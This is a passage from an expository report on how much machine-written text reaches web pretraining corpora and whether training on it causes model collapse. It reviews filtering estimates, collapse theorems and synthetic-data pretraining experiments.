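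There don't seem to be public figures that compare how often machine-written and human pages survive filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 7.2% of pages with ordinary reader comments survive Olmo 3's filters, but this figure doesn't separate machine-written pages from human ones. The evidence on classifiers suggests that fluent machine-written articles survive more often than human pages on the same topic. Topic weights may reduce or reverse this difference, and it's unclear which effect is larger.

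The 24% also describes one recent crawl, while a corpus usually combines many. About 15 of the 104 crawls behind Olmo 3 date from after ChatGPT's release. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that the machine-written share of all pages rose from roughly 2% to 11% across those crawls, averaging about 7%. If all 104 crawls were equally large and the older ones contained no machine-written text, around 1% of Olmo 3's raw pages would be machine-written.

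Deduplication could then have raised that share. It cut the number of documents to a quarter, so the average page had about four copies. If machine-written pages, being newer, had only 1.5 copies each, their share would have risen from 1% to almost 3%. A corpus built only from 2026 crawls would start with a far higher share.

### Attempts to measure it in a corpus

Hugging Face tried to track machine-written text in 2024 by measuring, in each web crawl, the frequency of expressions that ChatGPT was known to overuse, such as "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". The frequency stayed roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. The team had also trained small models on samples from each crawl separately, and those trained on the most recent crawls did well on benchmarks. Machine-written text therefore didn't seem to do serious harm, although the team cautioned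 that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

This test is now mainly of historical interest. Its latest crawls were from early 2024, when perhaps 7% of pages were machine-written, based on the growth rates above. Crawls also differ in other ways, such as which sites they cover. Marker words also seem to go out of date quickly, judging by Pew Research Center's more recent counts of "delve" and similar words.

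In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to screen a corpus before training. The method measures the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. The score is the distance between these values and those of a sample from before machine-written text was common, adjusted for how much each statistic normally varies and for the overlap between them.

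The tests so far are very small. On 36 artificial corpora of 20 documents each, the score rose with the contaminated share (a rank correlation of 0.93), but a measure of vocabulary alone did slightly better (0.97). The researchers wrote the "machine" text in this test by hand, using repetitive sentences, so even a crude measure of vocabulary could detect it, but fluent articles would be harder to detect.

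Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing suspicious text helps a model learn. They mixed eight invented facts with other text, 70% of it contaminated, and split the mixture into 37 pieces. They then removed different shares of the pieces, starting with the most suspicious, and trained a small model on the rest. They ran the test once with the handwritten sentences and once with text from a small language model.

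The researchers had expected pruning to restore lost accuracy, but the model had lost almost none. With nothing removed, it recalled all eight facts in the first run and seven in the second. Recall stayed the same until the team removed 75% of the pieces, which deleted some of the facts themselves, and it then fell to six and five. The researchers attribute the high recall without pruning to their design, which showed the model each fact often enough to memorise it whatever else was in the mixture. The experiment therefore does not show whether pruning would help with real corpora, though it does show that removing too much can delete good text.

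Cost is another obstacle. The three small models need at least 3,674 processor-hours per billion tokens when run in the simplest way on ordinary processors, or about 30 million hours for the 8 trillion tokens of web text in Olmo 3's pool. Graphics processors and batching would reduce this considerably, but all of Olmo 3's rules together cost only about $11,300 to run.

### Will developers keep filtering?

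Filtering may stop being worthwhile with enough computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of Common Crawl text and on five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept about half the tokens and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then measured how well each model predicted text from three other corpora. Most of the filters improved the smallest models, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained for long enough on the unfiltered text.

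A strict filter leaves so little text that a large model soon has to train on the same pages many times, while the discarded pages still contain something to learn. The researchers also suggest that a large model can train on junk without harming what it learns from good text. Even adding documents with their words in random order improved the larger models in most cases.

The samples had at most 10 billion tokens. Extrapolating to the full pool of 240 trillion, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on unfiltered text would give better results than training on text filtered with RefinedWeb, a common set of rules, at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. The prediction is quite uncertain because the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample. They expect filtering to remain important where computing power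 is scarce.

All the text in this study dates from before 2023, so probably little of it is machine-written. Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether a growing share of AI-generated content would be harmful. They expect harm from text that looks like good data but is wrong, and think such text was rare in their pool. A fluent repair guide with an invented step is an example, and current filters would probably keep it.

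Dropping filters wouldn't necessarily increase the share of machine-written text in corpora. Without any filtering or repetition, only length would affect r. If current classifiers favour machine-written pages, dropping the classifiers would let in more of those pages but lower their share of the corpus.

### Posts that platform owners already have

Social platforms are a second route, because their owners can train on posts without a crawler. X changed its privacy policy in 2023 so that it could train AI models on public posts. In 2025 it merged with xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, and barred outside developers from training large models on posts obtained through its API. Meta excluded its users' data from Llama 3 in 2024 but listed publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts among the training data for Llama 4 a year later. Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI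 in 2024.

These permissions and agreements show that posts can reach training data, but not how many do or what filters they pass through. An owner can remove machine-written posts more easily than other developers can, since it knows which accounts it has paid and which it has suspended for automation. But it might also select posts by views or reactions, which would favour the kind of post people produce for money.

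The content of short posts can also enter a corpus after a language model rewrites it. Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes 5.9 billion tokens of questions and answers that a language model made from Reddit posts. A filter for very short documents would have removed many of the original posts.

Even millions of posts amount to little text compared with a pretraining corpus. Bots reportedly published 7.75 million crypto posts on X on 9 January 2026, which come to about 390 million tokens if each post has 50. The 290,000 articles on the 18 sites with invented authors come to about 400 million tokens if each article has 1,400. Either set would be less than 0.01% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, even if none of it were filtered out.

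## When does training on machine-written text cause model collapse?

Researchers disagree about how likely model collapse is, largely because they assume different things about what happens to the old data when new models train on earlier models' output.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose we model adult height very simply, as a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. We draw n heights from it at random, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw n heights from the new curve, and so on. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. That curve's mean is the sample's mean, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average squared distance of the n heights from that mean.

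On average this variance is slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one:

expected new variance = old variance × (1 − 1/n)

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so 100 generations keep 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which gives a standard deviation of 6 cm. The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the previous one and later generations don't correct the difference. After 100 generations it is typically about 8 cm away from 170 cm.

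Rare heights disappear first. In the original curve, 32% of people are more than 10 cm from the mean, and one in 370 is more than 30 cm from it. If the standard deviation falls to 6 cm and the mean stays the same, 10% are still more than 10 cm away, but only about one in 1.4 million is more than 30 cm away.

Facts in text can be lost in the same way. If a repair tip appears in one of a million sentences, and a model that reproduces the frequencies perfectly writes a million new ones, the chance that none contains the tip is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, again about 37%. For a tip that appears ten times, the chance is about 0.005%. A model that only copied frequencies would give a lost tip a probability of zero, so no later generation could recover it. Real language models give some probability to sentences they have never seen, so they might still produce the tip.

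Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought this idea to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original data and often varies far less. They attribute collapse mainly to finite samples, but also to models that are too simple for their data and training procedures that fail to find the best fit. They also prove that the Gaussian's variance shrinks to zero even with a corrected estimate that is right on average. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while nearly all the others collapse.

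### The original experiment

In their language test, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with 64 more. They trained the next generation on these continuations, and so on up to generation 9. They ran the whole experiment five times.

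The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on real articles, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original data, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, it rose only slightly. In the paper's best-known example, they gave the models a passage about medieval church towers, and generation 9 continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

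This is good evidence that the mechanism can affect language models, but the setup favours collapse. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it removes unusual wording before training begins. The model was also very small by current standards, and they only fine-tuned it (trained an existing model further) instead of pretraining it from scratch. Even so, the later generations remained much better at predicting Wikipedia text than OPT-125m had been before any fine-tuning.

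### Replacing old data or adding to it

The most important assumption is that each generation's output replaces the data before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which new synthetic data is added to the original data and all earlier synthetic data.

Their mathematical result is for linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number y from d input values. The true relationship is y = x·w + noise, and the noise has variance σ². The first model fits n real examples. Each later model learns from answers that its predecessor gave to the same n inputs, with fresh noise added. The inputs are independent and equally variable, n is at least d + 2, and no new real data ever arrives. After t generations, the expected error on real data is

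- replacement: σ²d / (n − d − 1) × t
- accumulation: σ²d / (n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²).

The sum in the accumulation formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. This is because batch t makes up only 1/t of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the fitted model in proportion to 1/t and adds to the squared error in proportion to 1/t².

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could be the real reason for the difference. The researchers therefore looked at an intermediate case, where each model trains on a purely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would be. The table uses d = 10, n = 111 and σ² = 1.

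| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

More synthetic data slows the growth in error, but the error still has no upper limit unless the old data stays.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern when they pretrained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. Error rose under replacement and stayed the same or fell under accumulation. Even the "real" data in this test was machine-written, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. Replacement did more damage when the models sampled their text more conservatively, which fits the concern about beam search. Image models were a partial exception, because their error kept rising slowly even under accumulation, and generated faces lost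 details such as glasses.

Accumulating data also keeps a repeatedly fitted bell curve from collapsing. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved that if the pool starts with 100 real samples and nobody deletes anything, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value. If each generation's samples replace the previous ones, it falls to 37% after 100 generations.

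### Can a small synthetic share stop progress?

Developers collect more data because they expect a better model, so bounded error may not be good enough for them. In the accumulation formula, the error never falls below that of the first model. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows, even when most of the data is real.

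They also use linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture. A share m of the n examples is synthetic and follows a slightly wrong relationship between x and y. The average squared difference between the synthetic answers and the real ones, leaving out noise, is c². When n is much larger than d, the error on real data is roughly

σ²d/n + m²c².

More data reduces σ²d/n towards zero but doesn't affect m²c², so the error can't fall below m²c². With d = 100, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, if 1% of the data is synthetic, m²c² is 0.0001, and σ²d/n only falls to that level at a million examples. If 24% is synthetic, m²c² is 0.058, and it becomes the larger part of the error after about 1,700 examples.

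The paper's abstract gives 1% as an example of a share that can cause collapse, while a later survey, *Context Collapse* (2026), cites the result with 0.1%. Any share above zero creates a floor, so neither figure is a threshold. Giving synthetic examples less weight removes the floor only if their weight goes to zero, which would require the developer to know which examples are synthetic.

The best reason to take this seriously is that a small floor stays hidden until the dataset is very large. An experiment with 10,000 examples would not reveal a problem with the 1% mixture, and a laboratory that used far more data would discover it only after paying for the training. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the idea by training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on a mixture of simple stories and stories written by an identical model. When a moderate share of the stories was synthetic,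 the model improved more slowly as data was added. The researchers expected an eventual plateau but didn't observe one in this test.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that synthetic data is wrong in a consistent way, since only random mistakes average out as the data grows. But it also applies to consistent mistakes made by people. If error is measured against correct answers, hurried articles by badly paid freelancers create a floor below which error can't fall, yet models improved for years while training on a web full of such articles.

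Turgeman and Tirer reach a more hopeful result because the source of synthetic data in their model improves over time. Each new batch mixes fresh real samples with samples from the latest fitted Gaussian, with no way to tell them apart. The fit still converges to the truth for any fixed real share above zero, even 1%. Real samples improve the model, the better model produces better synthetic samples, and old mistakes make up a shrinking share of the pool. The two results differ in whether c² stays constant or falls over time. Newer language models make fewer factual and grammatical errors than those of 2023, but a habit that every generation shares, such as a preferred style, could persist.

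### One name for several problems

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of model collapse. Three concern the error on real data: it may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or keep growing without limit. Four others are about what the model produces:

- its output loses nearly all variety
- whole categories disappear or blur together
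- rare cases disappear
- it makes up things that the real data would never contain.

The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from more data, which is what *Strong Model Collapse* is about.

The same result can therefore count as collapse in one paper and not in another. In an earlier experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser's team cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

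Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic forms of model collapse depend on conditions that developers don't create. Older human text remains available after a model is trained, and synthetic text is added to it rather than replacing it. Datasets have also been growing, and filters have been getting better. The leading laboratories already have large amounts of text from before ChatGPT. This is probably the strongest point, because a developer whose new corpus produces a worse model can go back to the old corpus.

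Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long it would take to reach total collapse, when only a single item is left. They use the simplest case, where a model only copies frequencies and each generation replaces the last. The expected number of generations is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of variety. For a dataset as large as the public web, that means trillions of generations. But a tip that appears only once can disappear in the first generation, so the calculation doesn't show that rare knowledge is safe. They accept this. They forecast no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error, but they do expect models to lose some rare cases, and they consider it unclear how many and how fast.

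### What selection changes

All of these results assume that synthetic data enters training unchecked. Three of the researchers behind *Strong Model Collapse* also studied what happens when somebody checks it first. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong with probability e. A verifier keeps a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones, and a new model trains on what remains. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if

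e < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly wrong if e is above that value. The condition simply means that right answers outnumber wrong ones after the check. Without a verifier, the limit is 50%. A verifier that keeps 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones raises it to 80%, so even a model that is wrong 70% of the time can supply useful data.

Real tasks have no such sharp limit, but checking still helps. The team trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. When the model generated 50 answers per matrix, at least one was accurate to within 1% in 60.4% of cases, but its top-ranked answer was that accurate in only 19.2%. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original. Training on only the accurate answers nearly doubled the accuracy.

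Choosing a good verifier can be hard. In a second test, Llama 2 wrote news summaries and Llama 3 selected among them. Llama 3 was the better summariser, yet its selection worked about as well as random selection.

A slightly inaccurate verifier causes problems more slowly. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated rounds of linear regression with a verifier that accepts only examples close to its own predictions. Early rounds usually help if the verifier's bias is small, because the check removes random noise. Over many rounds, however, the model converges to the verifier's estimate instead of the truth. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but doesn't change the estimate the model reaches.

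Their experiments mostly support this. An image model that started with only 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds when a strong verifier chose its training images. It reached a score of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained on 60,000 real images (lower is better). With weak verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed.

### When clicks or money do the selecting

People who publish for money also select. They repeat what earned well and drop what didn't, and a platform may show popular posts more widely. The closest theorem is by Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. It covers people who generate several versions of something, such as four pictures, and publish the one they like best. The next model trains on the published versions. If people choose from very many versions, each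 kind of output changes according to

new share ∝ old share × e^reward,

where the reward measures how much people like it. The average reward rises towards its maximum, and the differences in reward disappear.

For example, suppose 10% of a model's posts are provocative, the rest are calm, and e^reward is 2 for provocative posts and 1 for calm ones. Provocative posts make up 18% after one round, 78% after five and 99% after ten. If half of each training set is the original data, their share still rises but settles at 25%.

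Paid posting differs from the theorem's setting in several ways. The theorem assumes that only the chosen versions enter training, whereas a crawler also copies articles that nobody read. Selection by clicks would affect the corpus only if authors stopped producing unpopular kinds of text, or if a platform's owner favoured popular posts when choosing training data. The theorem also assumes one model and a fixed reward, but X has changed its criteria for payment several times. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model, and identifies drifting preferences and lost diversity as risks.

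Selection by clicks can favor correct articles, since a dishwasher guide that works may get more links and visitors than one that doesn't. In the terms of Feng and colleagues, the effect depends on whether wrong articles survive more often than right ones. If both attract visitors equally well, ψ equals φ and selection by clicks doesn't improve accuracy. If wrong articles are twice as likely to survive, the limit on e falls from 50% to 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured φ and ψ for advertising income, and articles aren't always simply right or wrong.

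Authors can also manipulate the selection, as the reply groups on Telegram did. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested manipulated selection with an image generator and found that adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the generator.

### How the web compares with these assumptions

Most of the theorems assume a single model trained on its own output, while the web contains text from many models. If k models supplied equal shares of that text and made independent mistakes of the same size, the mistakes would partly cancel, and the floor in *Strong Model Collapse* would fall from m²c² to m²c²/k. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports the general idea that variety among models helps. But the leading models are trained on much the same web crawls, so their mistakes are probably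 far from independent.

Machine-written pages also contain information that didn't come from a model, whereas in the simple experiments nothing new enters after the first generation. The hair salon's owner has to tell the model the address and the prices, and somebody who asks it to polish a text supplies all the facts. Edited pages may therefore preserve rare facts while losing rare ways of expressing them. But repeated editing doesn't always narrow the wording. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a fixed model that repeatedly rewrites its own output, and notes that the variety of sentences can increase. No training takes place, so this process differs from model collapse.

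Old text mostly stays available, as accumulation requires, but it doesn't cover new subjects. If a dishwasher comes out in 2027 and models write nearly all the pages about it, there are no older human-written pages to dilute them. The relevant n is also much smaller for such a subject than for the whole corpus. With five pages and full replacement, 80% of the variance remains after one generation under the Gaussian formula, and 41% after four. Collapse would probably appear first in subjects that few people write about.

 

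Developers' filters also select text, though mostly not for correctness. If the result of Yi and colleagues carries over to language models, repeatedly filtering this way would move models towards whatever the filters favour, not towards the truth. This extrapolates considerably from linear regression, and developers also change their filters between models.

The machine-written share also changes over time. Turgeman and Tirer found that a fitted model can converge to the truth even if the real share of each new batch falls towards zero, as long as it falls slowly enough. But once more than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the mean improves more slowly than it would with real data alone. Their setup implies that at a synthetic share of 90%, halving the squared error eventually takes about 32 times as much data, compared with twice as much for real data alone. By Graphite's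 count, close to half of new articles are already machine-written.

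## What happens to models pretrained on mixed human and machine text?

Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo tested the effect of machine-written text directly. They used a detector from the company UncovAI to remove machine-written pages from FineWeb, a corpus of real webpages, then compared a model trained on the rest with a model trained on everything. Because removing pages also makes a corpus smaller, they prepared another version with some of the human pages removed instead. The model trained on less text, all of it classed as human, performed better, and they conclude that generated text "seems to deteriorate" a model's abilities.

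Nobody had produced or picked this machine-written text for training, so the test is more relevant to paid posting than most. The paper's summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Many of the pages that a detector flags also come from obscure commercial sites, so deleting them removes a lot of sales talk, which might be why the model improved. Hugging Face's own test on FineWeb suggests the opposite effect, since small models trained on its newest crawls did well on benchmarks.

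Comparing equally large crawls from before and after 2022 wouldn't settle the question either. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* describes 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some trained on text from different periods. Models did worse when their training text and the test data came from different times, and fine-tuning didn't fix this. A model trained on a 2026 crawl would therefore do better on recent questions and worse on old ones than a model trained on a pre-2022 crawl, whether people or machines wrote the pages.

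Most experiments avoid these problems by using text that the researchers generated themselves. The researchers then know exactly which pages are synthetic and can vary the share of synthetic text, but this text may differ from what people publish for money.

### Rewritten pages and generated textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Their human text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. A model with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-Instruct, supplied the synthetic text in two forms:

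- It rewrote crawled pages, either in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers.
- It wrote new textbook chapters of about 450 tokens, starting from keywords or outlines taken from crawled pages.

The team applied only light automatic filtering to the results. It then measured each model's loss, the average of −log p, on English text from 14 varied sources and on Wikipedia articles.

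| Training text | Result compared with Common Crawl alone |
|---|---|
| All rewritten pages | No clear gain, and a predicted disadvantage for larger models |
| Two-thirds rewritten pages | Better, and about as good as one-third |
| One-third rewritten pages | Reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in long training runs |
| All textbooks | Much worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Worse |
| One-third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

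In a finer search over ten ratios, the best share of rewritten pages settled at around 30%. This is an estimate because the search tested no ratios between 20% and 50%, but other runs with a one-third share support it. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small training runs and rose in larger ones.

These runs also test the prediction in *Strong Model Collapse* that any synthetic share puts a floor under the error. Kang and colleagues fitted their results to

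loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, so it corresponds to the floor. Every mixture of synthetic and crawled text had a lower estimated E than crawled text alone, and one-third Wikipedia-like rewriting had the lowest.

The theorem could still be correct, because it assumes that the real training data has the same distribution as the test data. Here the real data was an unfiltered crawl, while the test included books, articles and Wikipedia, so the human text had consistent faults. Rewriting may have removed more faults than it added. The raw crawl's word frequencies were the closest match to the test's, so rewriting didn't simply bring the vocabulary closer. E is also extrapolated from models far smaller than the leading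 ones.

Kang and colleagues call their evidence on collapse mixed, because rewritten text caused no visible decline in a single round of training but they consider the textbook results consistent with collapse. Their reading of the textbook results seems only partly right. A floor should do the most damage when there is a lot of data, but textbooks did the most damage when there was little, and the one-third mixture overtook the crawl as training went on. The textbooks' narrow range of content could explain the poor results without any collapse.

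### How much selection and accuracy matter

In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) tested similar rewriting against a stronger baseline. They took a crawl that had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated, and kept only the pages that scored highest on a quality classifier. They then trained some models on these pages alone and others on an equal mix of these and rewritten pages. The table shows average scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

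| Model size | Selected web pages only | With simply prompted rewrites | With RePro's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 19.0 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.6 | 28.3 | 29.7 |
| 2.8 billion | 35.4 | 34.0 | 36.7 |

The simply prompted rewrites came from the same Mistral model that Kang and colleagues used and were in much the same style. Such rewrites helped compared with a raw crawl but hurt the two larger models compared with good webpages. The two studies also used different ratios and measures, but the results most likely differ because much of the benefit of rewriting comes from cleaning up bad pages. Once a developer has filtered those out, rewriting has less to improve and can still lose information.

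RePro's rewriter has only 1 billion parameters in the version shown. Yu and Xiong trained it with rewards for improving a page's quality while keeping its meaning, structure and approximate length. They checked 30,000 pages and found that RePro kept 95% of the original main points. It left out up to 92% fewer points than the prompted methods did.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reported larger gains in *BeyondWeb* (2025). It selected good webpages and had small models rewrite them in many formats, for example as questions and answers or in a teacher's tone. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 40% rewritten and 60% ordinary web text, averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for the same model trained on ordinary web text alone. The model trained on the mix needed 23 billion tokens to match what the web-only model achieved with 180 billion.

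Part of that gain comes from choosing better source pages, since the ordinary text was a lightly cleaned crawl. The company's smaller experiments separate the two effects better. They used models of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, of which the first half was real web text. Only the second half varied:

| Second half of the training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The first half again | 45.5% |
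| Low-quality webpages | 45.6% |
| A model's continuations of real paragraphs | 46.2% |
| The real text that the continuations replaced | 46.2% |
| Rewritten low-quality pages | 48.6% |
| Rewritten high-quality pages | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb's full method | 50.4% |

Of the examples here, the continuations most resemble text that nobody designed for training. DatologyAI gave Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, the second half of each paragraph and prompted it to continue in the same style. The result was as useful as real text and slightly better than low-quality human pages. However, the differences are small, and Llama had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so it could add facts missing from the smaller model's other training data. A leading model would gain less from text generated by a model with no more knowledge than its own.

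DatologyAI has a commercial interest in these results, and The Decoder's *Reformulating web documents into synthetic data addresses the growing limits* notes that BeyondWeb isn't freely available for research. Still, Arcee AI used BeyondWeb and DatologyAI's other methods to build the training data for a commercial model, so the results don't come only from small trials.

*It's All Training* describes the most extreme case, models trained only on synthetic text. Their corpus, SYNTH, has almost 80 billion tokens, generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The developers split the articles into passages and had a model write roughly 100 questions per passage, varying the difficulty, the language and the kind of person asking. Another model answered each question using the passage and a related one. In a fifth of the cases, the right response was to refuse, correct the question or admit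 doubt.

A model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH beat two otherwise identical models, trained with equal computing power, by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended tasks. The paper describes this as a comparison with filtered web data, but one of the other models was trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. SYNTH also contains many questions with answers, while the other two models got only brief practice at answering them. Those two models scored no better than chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so the gap partly reflects a skill that SYNTH teaches and ordinary documents don't. The result still shows that a model can learn a great deal from carefully planned, purely synthetic text.

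### Why a content farm's articles may do worse

The synthetic text that helped most started from a source. BeyondWeb's models rewrote webpages, and SYNTH's worked from Wikipedia passages. The dishwasher article may start from only a popular search phrase, in which case its facts come from the model's memory. Of the text that Kang and colleagues tested, it most resembles the textbooks, which did much worse as training data than rewritten pages. Pages whose owners supply the facts, such as the hair salon's, are closer to the rewritten pages.

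In its test of rewritten high-quality pages, DatologyAI kept the originals in the training data alongside the rewrites, so the model could still learn details that a rewrite dropped. A web article written from scratch has no original to supply missing details.

Selecting text to attract visitors can also favour text that is less useful for training. In another of DatologyAI's tests, simply summarising webpages raised accuracy by 1.2 points over repeating them, apparently because summaries contain more information per token. Somebody who wants to fill a page with adverts has a reason to make the text longer without adding information.

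Laboratories also know which text is synthetic, so they can reduce its share when a test goes badly. Synthetic text on the web is unlabelled, and Myakala and colleagues point out that experiments on collapse show how models decline but provide no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled corpus is safe. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawled pages are machine-written, but this figure isn't comparable to the 30% synthetic share that worked best for Kang and colleagues. The first is a share of pages of every kind before filtering, and the second is a share of tokens in a finished training mix, counting only rewritten text as synthetic. An average can also hide topics in which models wrote nearly all the text.

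Machine-generated web text may be better than the laboratories' text in one respect, because the people posting it can use models far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. This hardly matters for rewriting, since a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters produced no better training text than one with 8 billion. But stronger models should make fewer mistakes when writing from memory, which depends much more on what the model knows.

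Together, these experiments suggest that a sudden collapse in ability is unlikely at the current share of machine-written text on the web. They don't rule out smaller losses, especially in knowledge that common benchmarks barely cover.

### Benchmark accuracy and calibration

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a limit of about 20% on synthetic text that would apply widely. They fine-tuned existing Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on five tasks rather than pretraining new models. Each model first learned from real examples and then generated new ones, which the researchers mixed into the next round of training without checking. They state that they did not study contamination of the web.

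The table shows the scores of the model with 6.9 billion parameters after one such round, at different synthetic shares.

| Task | 0% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 68.2 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 60.3 |
| Common sense | 58.3 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 49.1 |
| Factual questions | 36.7 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| School mathematics | 24.1 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Programming | 18.9 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 10.4 |

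Up to a 20% synthetic share, no score fell by more than 1.3 percentage points, which is consistent with the paper's claim that performance stays within 3% of the starting level. Relative to their starting scores, however, mathematics fell by 5% and programming by 7%. A model that solves only a quarter of school mathematics problems probably also writes many wrong solutions, and nobody removed them here. Some of the decline may also come from having fewer real examples, since the synthetic ones replaced them.

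The claim that larger models tolerate more synthetic data also depends on whether losses are measured relative to the original score or in percentage points. At a 30% synthetic share, the smallest model lost 38% of its mathematics score and the largest lost 16%, but in percentage points the smallest lost 3.1 and the largest 4.5. In the pretraining runs of Kang and colleagues, larger models benefited somewhat less from high synthetic shares. Mohri and colleagues found that large models cope well with junk, but the junk they added was obviously disordered text, not fluent articles.

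Du and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted answers into ten groups by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model averages 80% confidence in a group of answers and gets 65% right, the gap is 0.15. With 30% synthetic data in mathematics, the average gap rose from 0.08 to 0.14 after one round and to 0.28 after three.

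The paper presents the drop in calibration as an early warning because accuracy hardly changed in the first round, going from 24.1% to 23.8%. Yet its main results give 19.3% for what appears to be the same model, task and synthetic share. If that figure is right, accuracy fell at the same time as calibration, so there was no early warning. The paper is also inconsistent about the safe synthetic share for the largest model, which is about 16% by its formula but 27% in its text. The general pattern is plausible, but the 20% limit is too unreliable to apply to a pretraining corpus.

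### Wrong facts in fluent answers

A model can stay fluent while its factual accuracy declines. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that had already been post-trained. The researchers fine-tuned it for many rounds on short Wikipedia passages, replacing 25%, 50% or all of them with continuations written by the previous round's model. After each round, they tested it with 100 questions on each of five school subjects.

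The model went through up to three stages. At first it answered as well as before. Then its accuracy fell, although its answers still had the right form. In the last stage, which the paper reports for the all-synthetic runs, it produced nonsense. The decline began in early rounds when the text was all synthetic, around the middle of the experiment when it was 50% synthetic, and late when it was 25% synthetic.

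One of the paper's examples is a question about what two groups in ancient India had both opposed. The original model answered it incorrectly. When half of the training text was synthetic, the model gave the right answer in the first round, with 95% confidence. By the sixth round it had switched to a wrong answer, and by the eleventh it was 98% confident in that answer. So the model learned the fact from Wikipedia text and then lost it.

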